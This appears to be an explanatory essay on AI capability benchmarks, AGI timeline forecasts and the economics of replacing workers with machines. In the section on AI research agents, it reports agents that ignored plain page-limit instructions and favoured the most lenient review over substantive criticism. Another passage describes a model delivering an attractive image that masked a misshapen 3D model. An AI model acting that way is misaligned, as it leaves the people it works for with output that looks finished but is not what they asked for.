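Newer models have taken a different test of long professional tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon is first on the leaderboard with a pass rate of 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra has 42.6%. The leaderboard includes no human score, so it doesn't show how close any model is to an expert.

### Trials in medicine

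Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written case histories. Half could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for the others, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 on its own scored about 92%.

GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models would probably do at least as well on such cases. But the cases were written summaries, as in the MYCIN trial, and developers' figures for the latest models come from tests that resemble medical practice even less. OpenAI reports a score of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, a test in which another model marks answers to medical questions, and its table has no score for physicians.

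The MASAI trial in Sweden, by contrast, involved real patients. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, a program rated each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. The second method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% fewer readings and about the same rate of false alarms. This is strong evidence that the program was useful, but not that it could work alone, because a radiologist still read every scan.

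### Forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament needs no judges. The organisers ask questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates by March, and wait. A common measure is the *Brier score*,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if she is right and 0.64 if she is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

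ForecastBench, a continuing tournament, compares language models with *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. In October 2025 the superforecasters' average score, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.081 and the best model's was 0.101, where lower is better. That is roughly the difference between always giving a 72% chance to what eventually happened and always giving it 68%. The models had been improving steadily, and a year later the newest ones may well have caught up.

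No model can have memorised the answers to forecasting questions, because those answers don't exist yet. But someone other than the model writes the questions and decides exactly what counts as a yes. An intelligence analyst who estimated probabilities very well would still be bad at her job if she never noticed which events were worth asking about.

### Why the results diverge

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham found top scores of 74% on GDPval, 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and law. The length of the work doesn't explain these differences. The APEX tasks take people two hours on average, less than a third as long as GDPval's, yet models score lower on them. On the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took the freelancer longer. Some models can produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours,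 but fail to transcribe a piece of music.

Instructions matter more. GDPval gives the model the information it needs and little else, whereas an APEX agent has to find the right files among those of unrelated clients and half-finished projects. That comparison isn't clean, because APEX's task writers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect directly by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Employees have to work out context every day, often by asking a colleague.

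Win rates also count all losses equally. When Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals grade the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work usable but not as good as the human's. About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, catastrophic failures made up nearly 2% of all tasks.

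Even rare catastrophic errors can decide whether the machine is worth using. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that trying GPT-5 first saved $55 on an average task, reducing the cost from $361 to about $306. If the person checking missed one catastrophic error in every 55 tasks, the saving would disappear once such errors cost more than about $3,000 each. The estimate leaves out both these errors and the professionals' own mistakes. Nobody graded the professionals' work for catastrophic errors, so the machine may have been no worse than they were at avoiding them.

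A machine's score also depends on who judges its work and how much of it they see. One client on the Remote Labor Index wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model that didn't match it. A judge who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with people about older AI models. The AI judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

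Even a careful human judge sees only the finished product, so she can check the sums in an insurance report but can't tell that the author should have telephoned a witness. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. A model that matches experts on GDPval therefore matches them only on the part of each job that can be delivered as a file.

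### The example of AI research

AI agents already beat human experts at some tasks in AI research, such as finding settings that train a small language model faster, but these tasks leave out much of the job. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that they come with a number to improve and a program to measure it. A researcher also has to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle a question and recognise when an approach has failed.

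To test that part of the job, they took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 each question, along with six days, $3,000 worth of computation for its own thinking and more computation for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's work as if it had been submitted to the conference.

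The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without help. Most of the twelve collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

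Both papers were still clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand, and gave up the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

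The agents made poor use of the criticism they received. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and they treated the most lenient outside review as encouraging. They also ignored plain instructions. Both papers ran over the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

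Two papers are very little evidence, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this because anonymous review has worse problems. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of them. A company can also submit many machine-written papers and mention only those accepted.

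Another limitation is that no human researcher attempted the questions in six days, and the original authors had spent months on them, so a person might have failed too. But lack of time was probably not the agents' main problem, since both stopped with hours left and more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the failures recurred. They haven't yet published results for stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.

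## When do forecasters now expect machines to match experts?

Two months after Kirgis and colleagues described those rejected papers, two leaders of the AI industry said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was already here. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was slightly more cautious: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

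Neither man said what he meant by AGI, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's, and found that no test is generally accepted. Some of the tests require a body. In the Coffee Test, named after Steve Wozniak of Apple, a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Nobody has tested Astra on several of the abilities that the tests cover. The society also warned against crediting one system with what another has done. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow, for instance, came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and the company used Astra only to formalise and check it.

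The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had already agreed on. Both would count success on eight of its ten very different tasks as strong evidence of generality. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and another is to turn a published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Models have made great progress on both. A third is to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help. People could argue for years about whether a machine had done this, which is also the weakness of Simon and Newell's prediction about music.

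ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it kept to this when Astra got one. Musser found pioneers of the field divided as well. Ben Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. The two could agree about what Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, so a forecast of AGI means little without the forecaster's definition.

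### Surveys, panels and prediction sites

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys by Grace and colleagues, collected answers for another round in December 2024. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, but the answers are now about two years old.

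The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. AGI here means AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Dropping this assumption makes the experts' forecast later. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

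Anyone can enter a forecast on the website Metaculus, which gives more weight to people who have been right before. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the site's two most popular questions about general AI. The easier one requires a system that can pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires a system that can build a Lego set, get through a programmer's job interview and match experts at answering questions in any field. Each system must also pass a Turing test, but neither has to do an expert's whole job. In late July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

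Heads of AI companies tend to give earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, though in December 2025 he had thought it could be five to ten. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He has proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he has admitted using some urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously, which is a reason not to take his dates too literally.

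In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate an answer, which most people who make such forecasts have never done. She assumed that a machine would need about as much computing power as a human brain, estimated how much more it would take to train one, and asked when somebody would be willing to pay for it. Computing gets cheaper every year and companies spend more on AI, so eventually somebody can afford the training. Her median estimate was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her and partly because she had overestimated the cost of computing.

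### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task models can complete, and forecasters then extend the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gets it in three steps, which it sets out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

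1. It pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long.
2. It has the model attempt each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of *t*, which one can also write as

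*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives 50% when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and *b* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model spends on them; models usually finish several times faster. A model does not necessarily have an even chance at every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

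In May 2026, when METR published its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest tasks in its original collection took people about 16 hours, so any higher figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, a model that completes 80% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 32 hours if *b* is 2, 64 hours if *b* is 1, and 256 hours if *b* is 0.5. With few tasks near that length, a few lucky or unlucky attempts could determine which figure METR reported.

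### From 16 hours to a working year

A model's horizon would have to double about seven times to grow from 16 hours to the roughly 2,000 hours a person works in a year. How long that takes depends on the doubling time, which METR's original paper estimated at about seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used doubling times of four and 4.5 months.

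| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | Early 2028 |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | Autumn 2028 |
| 207 days (about seven months) | 4 years | Spring 2030 |

This arithmetic assumes that the doubling time stays constant. It could shorten if AI speeds up its own development, or lengthen if companies run out of money or computing power. The dates are also for a 50% chance of success. If, as in the example above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, a model would need two more doublings to complete 80% of such tasks, which would take another six months at the fastest rate and 14 months at the slowest.

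The calculation also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found this to be wrong for short tasks. Longer tasks were barely harder for the models than shorter ones in the range from about two minutes to 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's assumption worked better above half an hour, but nobody can tell from these tasks whether it would still work at 2,000 hours.

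A bigger problem is that a 2,000-hour task differs from a year in a job. METR times people who are new to a project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who knows the project well could do the same work faster. Its tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can score the results. METR also points out that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task. A physician spends much of her year on short consultations, so a machine might not need a 2,000-hour horizon to replace her. But a machine with that horizon might still be unable to persuade a frightened patient to have an operation.

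Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a similar reason for considering more than time horizons in their forecasts. They could not tell how long a horizon a machine would need to replace all of a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### A report from inside Anthropic

In November 2026 several forecasters brought their dates forward sharply, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The main result was that Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, as measured by an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR ruled out faster growth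 in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Research progress has only about doubled, so either they overestimated or something other than their own output limits the research.

The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Their latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), estimates that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Crediting AI with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about this figure. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of the group, yet his model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

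These forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

Lifland and colleagues tried several forecasting methods. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, while employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. A fuller model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gave February 2027, though the date moved later when they accounted for slow progress in May. The methods broadly agree, but most rely on about a year of data from the same company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

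Outsiders can't check much of that data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and reports the criticism that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that progress has sped up but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

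| Forecaster | Forecast made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can replace the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | AI passes the SAT, plays video games and passes a Turing test | August 2028 |
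| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | AI answers expert questions, assembles Lego and passes a Turing test | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if before 2100 |
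| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

### Why the dates are decades apart

Definitions explain some of the difference, but not all of it. A machine could replace AI researchers without knowing any cardiology, so a forecast of 2027 for one profession doesn't contradict a forecast of 2042 for every task. But a machine that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would easily meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, and Lifland and colleagues think such a machine could well exist more than 20 years before the panel's median date.

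Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The 2023 survey's gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations had appeared before. Alexander reports that when Grace asked 352 researchers both questions in 2016, the median answers were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. The researchers were also inconsistent about much nearer events. When asked what year AI would have a 50% chance of being able to sort images of unfamiliar objects into classes, they said about 2020. When asked how likely this was by 2026, they also said 50%, though six more years should have made it more likely. Alexander suspects that most of them had no settled view and produced one on the spot.

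The hardest disagreement to resolve is whether progress on tasks that a program can score will carry over to work that a program can't score. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the analysis to fields such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends from very different starting points. If the horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in programming and both double every four months, that field would reach programming's current level in a little over two years.

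But METR's newest results give some support to the opposite view. On 20 November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Newsroom America (2026), relying on MIT Technology Review, reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the models kept improving exponentially at some skills but remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

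Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI and Google figures on how their own employees use AI. On this work, models succeed only at much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that models complete 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. This is serious evidence against predicting dates by simply extending the trend. The figures could understate progress, though, if employees hand over harder tasks as the models get better. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, so his results and METR's report on Anthropic may both be right.

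### How forecasts since 2016 have turned out

The 2016 survey asked researchers when machines would reach 32 specific achievements, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 and found that six dates were too early and six too late. The researchers' date for the essay, 2023, was exactly right.

The forecasts in the 2022 round of the same survey were much less accurate. Nine of the achievements came sooner than the researchers predicted and none came later. Some had already happened before the survey began. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the researchers predicted that it would take until 2027 for a machine to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and managed five of the achievements, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

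Alexander thinks people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, rather than a date. In both surveys, the researchers put achievements that sounded easy about three years away and those that sounded hard about 50 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved about three years later. It would not have moved if the researchers had kept to the same date, and would have moved six years if they had kept to the same number of years away. If Alexander is right, the researchers surveyed in 2016 did well partly by luck.

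Metaculus forecasts have been just as unstable. The forecast for the easier question fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no good reason that Alexander could find, and dropped steeply in April 2022, after Google described its PaLM model.

Forecasts made in the past two years have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares Todd's own and other people's forecasts with what happened. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Clay Institute's, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than two years later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result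 by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters underestimated progress more than the AI experts did.

Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI might come by 2030. Many of the forecasts he checks are about benchmarks, where progress has been fastest.

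Predictions that were too early mostly came from well-known people in the field. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five predictions that had come due by September 2026, and judges that four failed. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd found the companies' leaders only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

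The deadline for Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is near. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected, by late 2026 or early 2027, "powerful AI" that would match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author was sceptical. Claude's part in the Riemann proof arguably meets Anthropic's standard in mathematics, but nobody has shown that AI meets it in most other disciplines.

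Some forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

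The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. People should change their forecasts when they get new evidence, and this group publishes its reasons, but dates that have moved by several years within twelve months could easily do so again.

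Forecasters have done better on the economy. Todd and most of the others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

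## If machines can do the work, is the replacement of people inevitable?

The economy may have changed little so far only because machines can't yet do most jobs. If they come to do every kind of mental work well, many people expect them to replace the workers who do it now, whether or not anyone wants that. The reasoning is:

1. Machines will be able to do the work.
2. They will be cheaper than people.
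3. Competition will reward the companies and countries that use them.
4. Nobody can stop everyone from building and using them.
5. So machines will replace people.

Economists call it *substitution* when a machine does work in place of a person. Substitution has happened many times while most people kept jobs and wages rose, so "the replacement of people" has to mean something more than substitution. It could mean that hardly anyone will have a job, or that hardly anyone will be able to live on what a job pays.

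### From Wiener to Mechanize

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made most of this argument in *Cybernetics* (1948), in a passage later reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. He wrote that no American labourer with a pick and shovel could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected computing machines to undercut people in routine mental work too. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

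Wiener also held the fourth premise. He thought scientists who suppressed the technology would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. But he didn't think the consequences were fixed. He wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling, and he went to American union leaders to warn them. They listened sympathetically but had no training for such large questions.

The fullest statement of the argument is *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and argue that barriers people put in its way will only delay it.

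Their evidence is that inventions tend to appear as soon as the inventions they depend on exist, often in two places at once. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Rival filings for the telephone reached the US patent office on the same day in 1876. After more than 10,000 years of separate development, the Spanish and the Aztecs both had irrigation, street grids, the number zero and standing armies.

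This is good evidence that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but weaker evidence about how people will use the invention. Two societies can have the same invention and organise their work quite differently. Ancient Mexicans, for example, put wheels on small clay animals but apparently never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

Barnett and colleagues anticipate the objection that people have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power in the United States. They reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but they point out that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. By contrast, the US government's efforts to control strong encryption in the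 1990s collapsed within five years.

Nuclear weapons are a mixed example, however, because governments failed to prevent them but did limit who has them and how they are used. Nine countries have them, though many more could have built them. No country has used one in war since 1945, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to roughly 12,000. Anyone who argues that the replacement of people is inevitable has to rule out similar restraint.

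### Whether machines will be cheaper

Nobody has shown that machines can't do the work, and on some tasks they already match experts. Barnett and colleagues go further, claiming that a machine can in principle perform any task. Even if this is true, it doesn't establish how much using the machine would cost.

They illustrate the economic case for full automation with cleaning. A vacuum cleaner helps a cleaner work faster, but somebody still has to be in the room. If a robot could clean by itself, a company could build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once. Its output would no longer depend on how many people were available.

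This advantage disappears if a person has to inspect every room. In the study by Patwardhan and colleagues, checking and redoing GPT-5's work used up most of the time it saved. More reliable machines would need less checking, so the cost should fall. But an employer needs finished work that she can trust, and for many jobs this still costs much more than running the model.

### Simon's reply

Suppose machines do become better and cheaper at everything. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who expected machines to be capable of all human work within twenty years, argued that people would still have jobs. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, he wrote, companies would use computers for the investments and executives for the grievances. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*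 (2002), by the economist Richard Langlois, discusses his reasoning.

This is the principle of *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less of other work to do it. Suppose a machine and a person can both analyse data and interview customers, equally well but at different speeds:

| | Analyses per hour | Interviews per hour | Analyses given up for each interview |
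|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is faster at both tasks, but the person gives up fewer analyses to do each interview. Suppose the company has one of each, both work eight hours a day, and it needs eight interviews a day. If the machine does the interviews, it spends two hours on them and does 60 analyses in the other six, while the person does eight, making 68. The company should have the person do the interviews instead, because the machine can then spend the whole day on analysis and do 80.

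According to the principle of comparative advantage, people and machines can both be fully employed, however productive each is. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* calls this the standard rebuttal to people who fear that machines will replace them.

But the job the person keeps may not pay enough to live on. Suppose the company can rent as many machines as it likes for $2 an hour. A machine does four interviews in an hour, so each interview costs $0.50. The person does one an hour, so no employer will pay her more than $0.50 an hour for interviewing. Analysis would pay her even less, at $0.20 an hour. She couldn't live on either wage at today's prices.

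If machine time were scarce and cost $80 an hour, her work would be worth up to $20. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while machines are expensive or in short supply. Working horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping them when their work was worth less than their feed.

### Wages in Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what this would mean for a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale University who also advises Anthropic on economics. His model assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Each kind of work *ω* can come from people or from computers:

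*X*(*ω*) = *L*(*ω*) + *Q*(*ω*) / *α*(*ω*)

Here *X* is the amount of work done, *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power used and *α* is how much computing power it takes to do one person's work. Once machines do all the work that growth depends on, a person who competes with them earns

*W* = *A* × max *α*(*ω*)

where *A* is the price of a unit of computing power and the maximum is over the tasks she can do. In other words, she does whatever would be most expensive to have a machine do, and earns what that would cost. The interviewer fits this formula exactly. Her hour of interviewing would take a quarter of a machine-hour and her hour of analysis a tenth, so she interviews and earns $2 × 0.25 = $0.50.

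The economy keeps growing after her pay stops rising. Suppose 1,000 people work as interviewers and together do as much work as 250 machines. If there are 750 machines, the people receive 250 / (750 + 250), or a quarter of all income. If there are 99,750 machines, the people receive 0.25% of it, though each still earns $0.50 an hour. In the long run, labour's share of income falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

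Replacing people with machines is a very long way off, on the figures Restrepo cites. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. These estimates are rough, and a machine might need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo also finds, more cheerfully, that total wages would be higher than before AGI. A wage of $0.50 would buy more than it does today if machines also grew the food and built the houses, because those would be cheaper too. He proves the result by imagining workers who move to a zone without AI and make everything for one another by the old methods, where they could live as well as they did before. A competitive economy would not leave them in jobs that produced less than that, so their wages outside the zone must be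 at least as high.

The proof assumes that people and computers are the only scarce resources. If workers also need land and energy, they have to outbid the machines' owners for them, and a farm may be worth more as the site of a data centre. Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of such resources. He adds that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, though someone who owned no land could be worse off. The result also concerns the total across workers, so some could lose a great deal while others gained.

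The losses could be sudden. Suppose interviewers earn $40 an hour because no machine can interview. If computing power is already cheap when someone writes a program that can conduct interviews, the most an interviewer can earn immediately drops to the cost of running the program, say $0.50 an hour. If computing power is scarce, automating interviews saves money only once computing becomes cheap enough, so wages adjust gradually.

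In Restrepo's model, comparative advantage would also preserve jobs reserved for people only in work that isn't needed for growth, which in his view might include the arts, hospitality and live performance. If growth depended on interviews and only people did them, the supply of interviewers would eventually hold back the whole economy. The price of an interview would then rise until it paid to use machines for interviews too.

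### Deciding, and answering for the result

The argument so far assumes that employers will use a machine whenever it is cheaper. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) gives several reasons why they might not. It focuses on software because AI is especially good at writing code and few regulations limit its use there.

They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that a team can answer for. AI has sped up the building enormously, but building was never most of the job. Studies they cite found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time writing code. If a developer spends a share *c* of her time on this and a machine does it instantly, she can finish at most

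1 / (1 − *c*)

times as much work. That is 1.1 times as much if *c* is 9% and about 2.6 times as much if *c* is 61%. In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that better models won't do much to change this. They argue that once a machine can make a decision, every competitor can use one to make it equally well, so the valuable decisions are the ones left to people. This is the least convincing part of their case. The agents that Kapoor and others tested on AI research failed mainly in judgment, but that judgment could improve, and if it did, people might have fewer decisions left to make.

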